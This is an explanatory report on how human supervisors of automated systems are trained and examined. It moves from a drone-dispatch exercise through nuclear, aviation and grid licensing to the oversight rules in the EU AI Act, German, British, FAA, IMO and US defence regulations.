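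A driving experiment published in 2026 suggests that practice helps more than instruction alone. Before taking over from an automated car in a simulator, 48 novice drivers took one of three courses. One was basic, one taught knowledge and attitudes, and one added practice to that teaching. Drivers who took the course with practice benefited most, including by scanning the road more widely. The scanning result was only just statistically significant, so it needs repeating with more drivers, but it is consistent with the spacecraft experiments.

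### An exercise for a supervisor of delivery drones

The following exercise, whose figures are invented, combines these methods. A trainee spends an hour supervising 12 simulated drones that carry 20 parcels from a depot to addresses around a town. The two goals are to deliver each parcel on time and to keep the drones from coming down on people. The instructor introduces the session as practice in dispatching and does not say whether anything will fail.

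Trainees have to lose something real when they make the safe choice. The training centre pays a €20 bonus on top of normal wages to anyone who delivers at least 18 parcels on time. By the 35th minute, delays at the depot have made two parcels late, so one more late parcel will lose the trainee the bonus. Anyone who diverts a drone also has to stay and write an incident report. The centre must actually withhold the €20, because if it always refunded the money, trainees would tell one another and soon stop treating it as a loss. To be fair, the terms should be the same for everyone, and losing the bonus should not affect who passes the course.

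In the 35th minute, drone 7 has 40% of its charge left. It is five minutes from its customer, and the return flight to the depot takes nine. The planning software displays "Battery sufficient to deliver and return. Continue?" At the same moment, a customer calls to ask where a parcel is, and another drone needs permission to land.

The message is wrong. The software assumes that the drone uses 1.5 percentage points of charge a minute, as a healthy one does. But a damaged propeller is making the motors work harder, and the battery log shows that the drone has used 24 points in the past eight minutes.

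| | What the software assumes | What the battery log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Charge used per minute | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| Charge needed for the remaining 14 minutes | 21 points | 42 points |
| Charge left on reaching the depot | 19% | None |

At the higher rate, the battery would run out about 40 seconds short of the depot, above a street market. The drone could reach a fenced landing pad three minutes away with 31% of its battery left. The two goals have conflicted since the propeller was damaged, but the trainee will discover this only by opening the log.

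The simplest acceptable answer is to send drone 7 to the pad and tell the customer that the parcel will be late. It is even better to also ask the depot to send a van for the parcel. The trainee can reasonably hold the next launches for a minute or two to check whether the software is wrong about other drones. Some trainees will suggest delivering the parcel and leaving the drone at the customer's address, which would use only 15 points and save the €20. This is acceptable only if they first check that there is a clear place to land and that the route avoids crowds, since they don't yet know why the drone is using so much power.

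Pressing "continue" without opening the log is wrong, even if the trainee later notices the fault and saves the drone. Grounding all 12 drones for the rest of the hour would protect people, but a trainee who does this without looking at the other logs has not learned to tell a faulty drone from a sound one.

Trainees should practise other versions on other days. In one, the charge falls too fast and the software displays nothing, which tests for an omission error. In another, the log shows heavy use during a steep climb, but the rate has since returned to normal, so the software is right and the trainee should continue. A trainee who has learned only to divert whenever the log looks odd will lose a delivery unnecessarily.

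### Debriefing

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples in 2013 and estimated that debriefing improves performance by about 25%. The debriefing should begin before the trainee sees the recording, because people's memory of their own priorities is unreliable. The instructor could ask:

- What did you know about drone 7 when you answered the message?
- Which readings had you opened, and what did they show?
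- What reading would have made you change your mind?
- When did you think about the €20, and did it affect what you did?
- Who would have been hurt if you had been wrong?
- Would you have done the same if the parcel had been insulin that someone needed within the hour?
- What would make this choice easier for you at work?

In the question about insulin, a late delivery is also dangerous. A good answer is to keep the drone away from the market and get the insulin there faster some other way, such as by sending a second drone immediately. Answering only that safety comes first is not enough, because both the people at the market and the person waiting for the insulin could be harmed.

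The instructor then plays the recording and compares it with the answers. Two trainees who both pressed "continue" may need quite different help.

| What the recording and the answers show | Likely problem | What to practise next |
|---|---|---|
| The trainee never opened the battery log | Complacency, or too much to do at once | Missed faults and wrong advice, first with a light workload and then with a heavy one |
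| The trainee opened the log but cannot say what it showed | Looking without seeing | Saying which number would change the decision before opening the log |
| The trainee knew the charge was too low and continued | Valuing the money more than the people below, or believing that the company does | A discussion of what an accident would do to the people below, with a manager who can say what the company will accept |
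| The trainee also diverted the drone in the version where the software was right | Distrusting the software too broadly | Pairs of similar cases, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice |

When a trainee knew about the battery but took the money, the instructor learns something useful from that choice. If the instructor responds with a lecture, the trainee will reveal less next time. It works better to ask what the trainee thought would happen, correct that if it was wrong, and run a different version of the exercise the same day. Roberts, Hanson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a 3M (mistakes, mentoring, and mastery) training program*, evaluated a course with a similar sequence for drivers who supervise partly automated cars.

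The centre should also run a new version about three months later, unannounced, during an ordinary training day. The failure-exposure experiments tested people at most a week later, so a company that wants to know how long the effect lasts among its own supervisors will have to measure it.

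## Operator licences in nuclear power, aviation and electricity grids

A training centre can make a trainee forfeit €20 and see what they do. A licensing authority has less freedom, because its decision can end a career and has to be fair to candidates at different sites with different examiners. Authorities in nuclear power, aviation and electricity grids have spent decades developing examinations under those limits. The examinations in all three fields check that operators know what has to be protected, and they test some conflicts between goals, mostly ones that a rule has already settled. They show very little about whether a candidate values a goal.

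### One candidate for a reactor licence

A senior reactor operator needs a federal licence to direct the control room of an American nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, last revised in 2021, describes how a candidate earns the licence.

The examination starts from a job analysis, a breakdown of what the work requires. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations listed nearly 800 tasks and more than 28,000 items of knowledge and ability. The NRC kept the items needed for safe operation, and calls anything that helps efficiency but not safety an "inappropriate focus" for its examinations. This keeps out trivia, but it also leaves out one side of the most common conflict in normal work, between safety and efficiency, so examiners have no reason to ask what a shutdown would cost.

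Experts then rated how important each item was to safety. The NRC's *Knowledge and Abilities Catalog for Nuclear Power Plant Operators*, written for the Westinghouse AP1000 reactor, groups the plant's systems under nine safety functions, such as removing heat from the core. Some items cover the reasons for an action, including why a crew might shut down the reactor when the grid is in trouble. Candidates who know these reasons understand something about how the plant's goals depend on one another.

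The candidate's plant turns its job analysis into learning objectives. An objective might be "explain when the crew must start feed-and-bleed cooling, and why". The NRC prefers questions that require analysis to those that require only recall, and sorts questions using Bloom's taxonomy of knowledge. The examination does not use the companion taxonomy of attitudes, which Krathwohl, Bloom and Masia published in 1964.

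The written test has 100 multiple-choice questions and lasts nine hours. The candidate needs 80 correct answers overall, including at least 18 on the 25 questions reserved for senior operators. The test includes questions about which critical safety function to restore first. These present a conflict between goals, but the candidate only has to remember the official ranking.

The candidate then attempts 15 short practical tasks and must complete at least 12. In some tasks, the usual method fails and the candidate has to switch to another, but that method is also in the plant's procedures.

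The simulator test consists of two or three scenarios of about 60 to 90 minutes. Each includes at least two critical tasks, which are actions that the crew must get right to keep the plant and the public safe. Examiners must agree in advance on what counts as failure. The NRC gives an example of a poor standard, which tells the operator to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet it. With a proper limit, a supervisor who delays a drastic step for too long will fail the task. Such practice might have helped the supervisor at Davis-Besse.

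But caution has no downside for the candidate here, because no real output is lost and the examiners do not count a careful, deliberate reduction in power as a serious error.

The test comes closest to assessing values in its score for timely and decisive action, which includes showing concern for the safety of the plant, staff and public. This is one of four scores, each from 0 to 3, that make up the grade for directing the shift. It has a weight of 0.3, so a candidate who got 0 for it and 3 for the others would have a grade of 2.1, and anything above 1.8 is a pass. A candidate who failed more than one critical task would still fail the test, and an examiner can recommend failure for a single error with serious consequences, if headquarters agrees.

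After passing, the operator keeps training. Federal rules require an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years, and the plant normally runs both. If the NRC runs the simulator test, it mainly grades the crew as a team.

### Reactors that do not rely on their operators

Part 53, a newer set of rules, treats some operators very differently. It was published on 30 March 2026 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026) and took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). Companies can choose whether to license a new reactor under it.

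Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that the rules create a class of "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", whose designers have shown that the plants can meet the safety criteria for accidents without human action. Their staff can work as "generally licensed reactor operators". A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, so the NRC does not examine and license each operator. The company trains and tests them instead.

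There is a good argument for this, since a federal examination in starting a pump is expensive and achieves little if nobody has to start the pump to protect the public. But the operators at Three Mile Island caused damage by interfering with pumps that had started correctly on their own. Operators' mistakes may still harm a plant that doesn't need their help, so their training should cover when to leave the automation alone. They will also still face pressure to put off maintenance. The company's own test could include these choices, and would have to if the NRC's no longer does.

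Companies with other reactors may also get more freedom over examinations. The NRC has issued interim guidance on how its staff will judge proposals for examinations that depart from the usual standards.

These rules may soon change again. Power Magazine reported that a proposal issued in July 2026 would amend Part 53, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists the final version as expected in February 2027. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* includes another planned rule that would affect Part 55, which governs operators' licences. The September schedule put the final version of that rule at the end of March 2027.

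### Airline pilots

Pilots' simulator checks used to consist mainly of a fixed list of manoeuvres, such as an engine failure at take-off, so pilots could rehearse them. Competency-based training starts instead from a description of what a competent pilot does in any situation. Evidence-based training is a version of this that uses accident reports, flight recordings and training results to decide what pilots should practise. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) published its *Manual of Evidence-based Training* in 2013, and European rules now let airlines use the method in place of their recurrent checks.

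A European pilot on such a programme goes to the simulator about twice a year. Each session opens with a realistic flight, which the instructor assesses. The pilot then practises manoeuvres that depend on handling skill. Finally, the crew flies more scenarios, which the instructor can pause to coach them. The instructor grades competencies such as communication, workload management and decision-making across the whole flight.

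These competencies include managing the flight path with automation and flying by hand. A competent pilot chooses a suitable mode, notices when the automation changes mode by itself, and takes over if the aircraft is not doing what it should. The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to train pilots in monitoring, in using the automated systems and in flying without them. It treats managing the aircraft's path as the goal and automation as one means of doing so. This priority is right because a crew that thinks its task is to get the autopilot into the right mode may keep pressing buttons, as at Nagoya, when it should disconnect the autopilot and fly.

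These assessments test conflicts between goals more directly than the nuclear examination does. An instructor can give a crew a sick passenger, bad weather at the nearest airport and little spare fuel for reaching another. Two crews can choose different airports and both do well, because the instructor assesses how they found out the facts, compared the options and reviewed the decision. ICAO's description of good problem-solving includes persevering without reducing safety, so the ranking of goals is part of the standard.

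Even so, passing does not show that a pilot will act on that ranking. Airline pilots practise go-arounds in training, yet on real flights they rarely break off an unstable approach. Flight recordings are better evidence of what pilots value, because they cover every approach, including those with no examiner on board. But airlines usually remove pilots' names from the recordings and promise not to punish pilots for what they contain, since pilots would otherwise have good reason to oppose the monitoring. An airline can therefore learn that its pilots continue too many unstable approaches, but cannot easily use the recordings to decide who keeps a licence.

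### The blackout of August 2003

Events in Ohio on 14 August 2003 strongly influenced the training rules for grid operators. At 2:14 p.m., the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company, stopped working. The operators did not know this and took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Technical staff learned that the computers were failing but did not tell the operators about the alarms. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off. People at other companies phoned to report trouble, but the operators did not connect the reports.

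Just before 4:06 a fourth line shut off, and the failure spread across parts of eight states and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded in 2004 that the operators could have prevented the spread by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line shut off. The blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts, 41 times as much. If every lost megawatt did equal harm, cutting off those customers would have been worthwhile once the chance of a wider collapse passed about 2.4%. But the operators did not know they had an emergency, so telling them to be bolder would not have helped.

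According to FERC, the US energy regulator, the task force called for grid operators, computer support staff and their supervisors to be trained to recognise and respond to abnormal behaviour in automated systems. In *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010), FERC proposed approving rules that would require grid organisations to set up training programmes, verify that each operator could perform their assigned tasks, and train operators for emergencies.

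The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these standards. *PER-005-2 — Operations Personnel Training* requires a systematic approach, which means building the training around the tasks that affect the grid's reliability. *PER-003-2* covers certification. Someone without a certificate may do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator, who has ultimate responsibility for it.

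To be certified, a grid operator must pass a multiple-choice computer examination on subjects such as balancing supply and demand, controlling voltage and handling emergencies. The examination therefore tests knowledge of the system's goals, and it can include questions about when to cut off customers. But certification does not require a simulator test, so candidates do not have to make that decision under pressure in front of an examiner. A correct answer also does not show whether a candidate would cut off a city in practice.

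The rules partly make up for this by specifying who decides. NERC's standard TOP-001 requires transmission operators to keep their area reliable, by acting themselves or by instructing others. Recipients must comply unless the action is physically impossible, unsafe, illegal or damaging to equipment. EOP-011 requires plans for manually cutting customers' supply fast enough to be useful. An earlier standard, EOP-003, explicitly ranked the goals. When other remedies had run out, operators had to cut off some customers rather than risk an uncontrolled collapse.

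The task force also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut supply under approved guidelines. This protection matters as much as the training, because an operator who is only moderately committed to the grid's safety may still do the right thing if they will not lose their job for it.

Texas operators used this authority on 15 February 2021, when extreme cold shut down power stations across the state. The grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply, stayed dangerously low for more than four minutes. After about five more minutes, many more generators could have shut down. The operators ordered power cuts that eventually reached 20,000 megawatts and kept the grid from collapsing. But many homes went without heat for days, and more than 200 people died in the storm and its aftermath. An examination that treats cutting supply as the safe answer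 would leave out the harder decision of whom to cut off and for how long.

### How examiners score judgement

Much of this depends on how an examiner scores a decision. A behaviourally anchored rating scale describes the conduct that earns each score. The psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall introduced the method in 1963. People who know the job write examples of good and bad performance, and a second group sorts the examples by the quality they illustrate. The designers discard examples that the second group sorts differently, because they are ambiguous. Judges then rate the performance in each remaining example, and the rating sets the example's place on the scale.

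The NRC's form for testing established crews uses anchors of this kind. Three of them, in shortened form, are:

| What the examiner rates | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The crew acted early | The crew was slow in minor instances | The crew acted too late and the plant's condition worsened |
| Directions that show concern for safety | Orders let everyone work together safely | A few orders were wrong, trivial or hard to carry out | Orders hindered safe work, or the crew had to explain why not to follow one |
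| Understanding the effects of its own actions | Everyone understood them | The crew made small mistakes and corrected them | The crew seemed not to know or care how its actions affected safety |

These descriptions give examiners something definite to look for, but they barely cover values. The second row is meant to measure concern for safety, but it describes the quality of the orders, so a supervisor who cares only about passing could earn a 3. In the third row, the original wording for the lowest score, a 1, is that the crew acted "without knowledge of, or with disregard for, the effects on plant safety". Crews that don't know the effects therefore get the same score as crews that disregard them, although a lesson on the plant would help only the first group.

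Scores also depend heavily on outcomes. Under the NRC standards, examiners must link every score of 1 to a critical task. A crew fails if it gets two 1s within one area of competence, or a single 1 for an error that endangered the plant or the public. Poor judgement that happens to do no harm will therefore usually have little effect on a crew's result.

European airlines use five-point scales to grade pilots on both conduct and outcome. The lowest grade means the pilot rarely showed the expected behaviour and the result was unsafe. The middle grade means the pilot regularly showed many of the expected behaviours and the flight was safe. An instructor can therefore give a low grade for a careless decision that turned out well.

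Examiners can disagree even when they have anchors to rate against. When Mavin, Roth and Dekker (2013) had pilots and flight examiners assess the same recorded performances, the ratings varied considerably, including among the examiners. In *The Reliability of Instructor Evaluations of Crew Performance* (2002), Brannick, Prince and Salas found that instructors agreed reasonably well about what they had watched, but that a crew's score in one situation was a poor guide to its score in another. Better anchors won't solve that second problem, which requires observing people in more situations. A reactor candidate's judgement is observed in only two or three scenarios.

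European airlines have to check whether their instructors grade consistently. The NRC has examiners compare notes after each scenario, and a chief examiner reviews the grades. Both precautions should help, though agreement between examiners doesn't prove that they are measuring the right thing.

There is much less evidence on whether scores predict job performance. The NRC instead defends its examinations on the grounds that they cover the important parts of the job, resemble the work, and separate people who meet the minimum standard from those who do not. Comparing scores with later performance would be difficult. The US has about 5,200 reactor operators. If each made a serious error once in 1,000 years of work, there would be about five errors a year, all by people who had passed. People who fail are not allowed to operate reactors, so nobody can see how they would have performed. A licence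 is good evidence that someone could do certain tasks on the day of the test, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle an unusual situation four years later.

### How quickly skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled studies of skill loss. People tested soon after training had lost almost nothing, but after more than a year without practice their performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, a very large loss. They lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones. Most of the studies used simple tasks, so the figure should not be applied directly to a control room.

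Experienced pilots show a similar pattern. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control skills were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who said they usually kept their minds on the flight while the automation was flying did better at these tasks. The result cannot show that paying attention preserved the skills, but it is a reason to give operators something to work out during quiet periods.

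These results suggest testing diagnosis more often than manual skill. Licensing rules, however, are mostly based on time worked or time since the last renewal. A reactor operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must do supervised shifts before resuming licensed duties. This keeps operators familiar with the control room, but they can work every shift for a year without diagnosing a serious fault. Grid operators generally renew their certificates every three years by completing approved training, some of it on simulators.

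Evidence-based pilot training repeats some topics more often than others. Pilots cover some, including manual flying and managing automation, in every session, others once a year and the rest at least once every three years. A power company could use its own records to set similar intervals. It would test crews on faults they last practised three, six or twelve months earlier, and schedule earlier practice for any they had forgotten how to handle.

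### Whether examinations reward following procedures

Much about the nuclear test supports the critics. Examiners grade compliance with procedures as a separate competence. They define an error as a departure from an established standard, such as a plant procedure. They work from a list of expected actions, and many critical tasks come directly from the emergency procedures.

Each critical task must also have a known way to succeed and a measurable limit. The scenarios that Mumaw and colleagues wrote for the NRC would not qualify, because they had no correct answer. An examiner's list would also not easily accommodate the crews in Roth and colleagues' study who skipped steps that would have cut off their cooling water. An examiner can ask such a crew to explain its actions and can depart from the normal grading, but must justify this in writing and get headquarters to agree, so a candidate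 who is unsure would be wise to follow the procedure.

The regulator has good reasons for wanting this. US law requires uniform conditions for licensing operators, and examiners in different regions would struggle to grade originality consistently. Candidates who fail can challenge the decision, so the examiner needs to show what the right action was and where the candidate could have learned it. Procedures also let crew members predict each other's actions. They can protect the reactor core even when a crew has misunderstood the fault, as in Roth and colleagues' simulated emergencies.

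The rules also allow exceptions in emergencies. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a nuclear plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate action within the conditions is apparent. At minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. Airline captains may similarly break flight rules as far as an emergency requires. Senior operators can learn these rules for a written test, but recognising the rare situation in which one applies is much harder, and a test built around expected actions is badly suited to assessing that skill.

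The NRC says its examinations are meant to establish minimum competence, not to identify the best operators, so it is sensible for them to reward following procedures. This becomes a problem if a plant treats the examination as a complete description of the job, because instructors will spend their time on whatever a candidate can fail. Plants already bring licensed crews back to the simulator for regular retraining. They could leave some of those sessions ungraded and use them for emergencies with no right answer, where an operator can argue for departing from the procedure without risking a licence.

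## Rules for people who supervise newer autonomous systems

Reactor operators, airline pilots and grid controllers must generally pass an exam before they work unsupervised. Most people who supervise AI systems, driverless vehicles or remotely controlled ships face no equivalent test. Lawmakers have mostly regulated the companies, requiring them to use trained staff and give them a way to intervene. The rules contain much less about what the staff must learn, and hardly anything about choosing between goals. In some of these laws, "operator" means the company, and the person at the screen is an overseer, a technical supervisor or a flight coordinator.

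### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act concern training. Article 4 covers nearly every company that sells AI systems or uses them at work. From February 2025, it required companies to do their best to ensure that staff had enough "AI literacy", which means the knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this requirement from 27 July 2026. Companies must now take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

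According to the amendment's preamble, the duty was changed because a strict one did not suit every kind of company and was a particular burden on small ones. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, describes the duty as shifting towards governments, which must now support companies' efforts. But the amended article still places a duty on companies. The main change is in what they have to prove, and a list of who attended a course may now be enough.

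The European Commission's *Article 14* is more demanding but covers only high-risk systems, such as those used to hire people or run critical infrastructure. Suppose a town's waterworks buys an AI system that controls its pumps and chlorine doser. The company that sells the system must design it so that the person overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse a decision, and to stop the system in a safe state.

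The seller must also enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias. A warning on the screen might satisfy this wording but would probably do little good, since a warning alone did not protect most of the students in Bahner's spacecraft experiment.

The requirement for a stop button is more useful, though it leaves out the hardest part of the overseer's decision, which is knowing when stopping will do harm. At the waterworks, stopping the pump is normally the right response to a broken doser, but not during a warehouse fire.

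When an AI system identifies someone remotely, for example from their face, Article 14 also requires that two people with the necessary competence, training and authority separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt. Separate confirmation is important because teams are prone to automation bias too, and a second person who has already seen a colleague's answer may just agree with it.

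The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the company has reason to think that using the system as instructed may be dangerous, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the regulator. This puts safety ahead of output, but the duty falls on the company, so the supervisor on shift still needs to know whether they can suspend the system themselves.

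The article does not specify a syllabus, training hours or a test, and it lets companies organise oversight as they like. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of compliance. Such a chart can show who is responsible for the waterworks' AI system, but not whether that person could tell a failing doser from a failing sensor.

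### When the Act applies, and to what

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley attributes the longer delay mainly to unfinished technical standards. The Omnibus did not change the wording of either article.

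Even after those dates, the Act will not cover a high-risk system that was already on the market unless its design later changes significantly. A private water company that bought its system in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design would have no duty under Article 26 to train the overseer. But if the system was meant for a public authority, the seller and the authority would have to comply by 2 August 2030.

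The Act also wholly or partly exempts most of the machines that people associate with autonomy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly to products covered by certain other EU laws, including cars, aircraft, ships' equipment and, since the Omnibus, machinery. The EU can write similar requirements into those other laws. Systems used only for military purposes are outside the Act altogether.

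AI that helps run a water or electricity supply can still count as high-risk, but only if it is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a system used solely to improve performance or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Deciding whether a system qualifies takes some understanding of how the plant's goals depend on one another. For example, a program that lowers the water level in the tank to save electricity can also make the water less safe.

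AI coding agents are not normally high-risk, so usually only Article 4 covers the developers who supervise them. The duty it imposes is light, even though these agents may be able to delete a company's records.

### Technical supervisors in Germany

German law is more specific about who may supervise a driverless vehicle. Any such vehicle on a public road needs a technical supervisor, who does not have to watch it continuously. The supervisor must be a natural person who can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve alternative manoeuvres, according to JD Supra's *German Federal Council Clears the Way*. The detailed rules are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a transport ministry ordinance last amended in May 2026.

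*Ordinance for autonomous vehicles*, which the law firm Noerr wrote shortly before the ordinance became final, reports that supervisors need a technical degree or a state technician's certificate, among other requirements. Germany's Road Traffic Act also requires manufacturers to offer training in how the vehicle's driving functions work and what the supervisor has to do.

The same Act makes supervisors choose between conflicting goals. A presentation by Fischer (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, quotes the relevant section. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself into a state of minimal risk, which usually means stopping somewhere safe, and then suggest ways to continue. For example, if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane beside a solid white line, the vehicle stops and proposes to cross the line. The supervisor has to weigh the stranded passengers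 and the growing queue against the chance that the cameras have missed a cyclist.

The law specifies the vehicle's priorities much more precisely than it specifies how to prepare the supervisor for this decision. In an unavoidable accident, the vehicle must give human life the highest priority and may not rank people by personal characteristics. It must also reject any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger someone. An engineering degree helps the supervisor understand why a sensor has failed, but it gives them no practice in deciding whether to cross the line.

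Noerr thought the qualifications were too strict and would make commercial services considerably harder to run. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, complains in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that companies have still not moved from trials to regular service, and asks for rules that are more practical and cheaper to follow. The technology and vehicle costs may also be holding companies back, so the delay is weak evidence that the qualifications are to blame.

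A separate German ordinance covers people who drive vehicles remotely. Automotive World's *Germany sets out framework for teleoperated cars* reported that a five-year trial would begin in December 2025. Remote drivers steer the vehicle themselves from a control centre, so they need driving skills that a technical supervisor might never use.

### Licensed companies in Britain

Britain will license the company instead. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that runs vehicles with nobody in charge on board will need a licence and be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The Act leaves the detailed conditions to later regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, with small passenger services starting earlier under permits.

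Under such a system, a company can't protect its own record by blaming a remote assistant for a bad decision, so it has an incentive to train its staff properly. This incentive is strongest for frequent problems, such as vehicles blocking junctions, because the regulator will see them often enough to threaten the company's licence. It is weaker for rare accidents, because a company could train its staff badly for years before anything serious happened.

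### Drones beyond visual range

The United States plans to make a similar change for drones. As CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains, most commercial drones must currently stay within sight of a pilot or an observer unless the company has an individual waiver. The pilot also needs a certificate, which requires passing a written test. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond visual range. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported on 3 December 2026 that the final version was still under federal review.

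The proposal would require each company to appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who would watch over the flights. Autonomy Global's *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule* describes this as a shift from licensing individual pilots to company-run recurrent training for each role. According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise. The supervisor would not need a specific FAA certificate, according to Drone U's *New FAA Regulations*. All three publishers serve the drone industry, and two sell training.

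Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) notes that, under the proposal, the operations supervisor would also have to make sure that staff training was adequate. This would give one named person both the duty to train people and the final say over flights. But the same person may also have to meet a delivery target. If two flight coordinators are due for an afternoon of emergency practice during the Christmas rush, the supervisor has to choose between the practice and the deliveries, and nobody outside the company needs to know which they chose.

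### Remotely controlled ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is writing a code for autonomous ships. In 2023 its working group agreed that every such ship should have a human master who is responsible for it and has the means to intervene when necessary. The master may be ashore. Several masters may be responsible for a ship during a voyage, but only one at a time.

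Under the timetable the IMO set in 2025, its members were to adopt a voluntary version of the code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. The international convention on seafarers' training covers people serving on board, so it does not automatically cover someone who controls a ship from an office. Until a mandatory code fills that gap, national authorities largely have to decide what remote staff must learn.

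A master's certificate is a good foundation, because a ship's master has already learned how to avoid collisions and what a storm does to a cargo. But a master working ashore loses some of the clues available on the bridge, such as the feel of the ship starting to roll more heavily, and has to notice the change on a display. A master who takes over halfway through a voyage also has to learn what the ship is doing and why.

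University of Southampton researchers analysed the Watchkeeper drone crash to find lessons for remotely controlled ships. A remote master could misread a camera view as easily as the drone's crew did, and would need practice at comparing the view with the ship's speed, position and current mode. The researchers drew these lessons from aircraft, though. A ship's master usually has more time to think, but the ship may take several minutes to stop.

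### Autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The version issued in January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It still allows weapons that, once someone has activated them, select and attack targets without a person approving each shot, though many of these must pass a review by senior officials.

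The directive's training requirement is more specific than most. It requires operators and commanders to understand what the system's autonomy can do, how it works and where its limits are in realistic operational conditions. The controls must be easy for a trained person to understand, give clear feedback about the system's status, and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These requirements address much of the misplaced trust and mode confusion behind the Patriot incidents of 2003.

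These rules do not specify how much judgement is "appropriate". An operator defending a base against a dozen incoming missiles has a few seconds, and may have to choose between letting the system fire at everything and risking the base. The directive requires people to take appropriate care and obey the law of war and their rules of engagement, but it leaves each military service to decide how to prepare operators for that choice.

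### The rules compared

The table covers what each set of rules requires, though a careful company or military service may do more. It describes Part 108 as the FAA proposed it and the ship code based on the principles agreed in 2023.

| Rules | Who is covered | What they must be taught | Must they practise conflicts between goals? | Can they stop the machine? | Is there an examination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
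| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who work with AI | AI literacy suited to the job, with no set level | No | Not addressed | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 | Overseers of high-risk AI | Whatever training is "necessary" | No | Yes | No |
| Germany, driverless vehicles | Technical supervisors | Vehicle functions and the supervisor's tasks | No, though the job includes one | Yes | No separate one, but they need a technical qualification |
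| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act | Companies, and their staff through them | Left to regulations and licence conditions | Not in the Act | Left to regulations and licence conditions | Not in the Act |
| US Part 108, proposed | Drone supervisors and flight coordinators | Training for the role, run by the company | Not specifically | Yes, the supervisor has final authority | No federal certificate for supervisors |
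| IMO code for autonomous ships | Masters, on board or ashore | Largely left to national authorities for staff ashore | Not in the agreed principles | Yes, the master must be able to intervene | Certificates for crew on board, but no common one for staff ashore |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Weapon operators and commanders | The system's functions, abilities and limits in realistic conditions | Not specifically | Often, but some weapons need no further input once activated | None in the directive |

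Most of these rules give somebody the power to intervene. They are weakest on practising conflicts between goals, though reactor and airline examinations do include some.

### What the rules leave out

The rules rarely specify how much an overseer should achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person also has to notice that the AI is wrong and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, because the person corrects the AI when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right.

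Each level requires different training. At the waterworks, an overseer who is there for handover needs to practise running the pumps by hand. One who is there to catch mistakes needs to practise with wrong doses that look plausible. For synergy, the overseer also needs to practise with correct doses that look strange, to learn when not to interfere. "Necessary" training under Article 26 could mean any of these, so a company can choose the cheapest.

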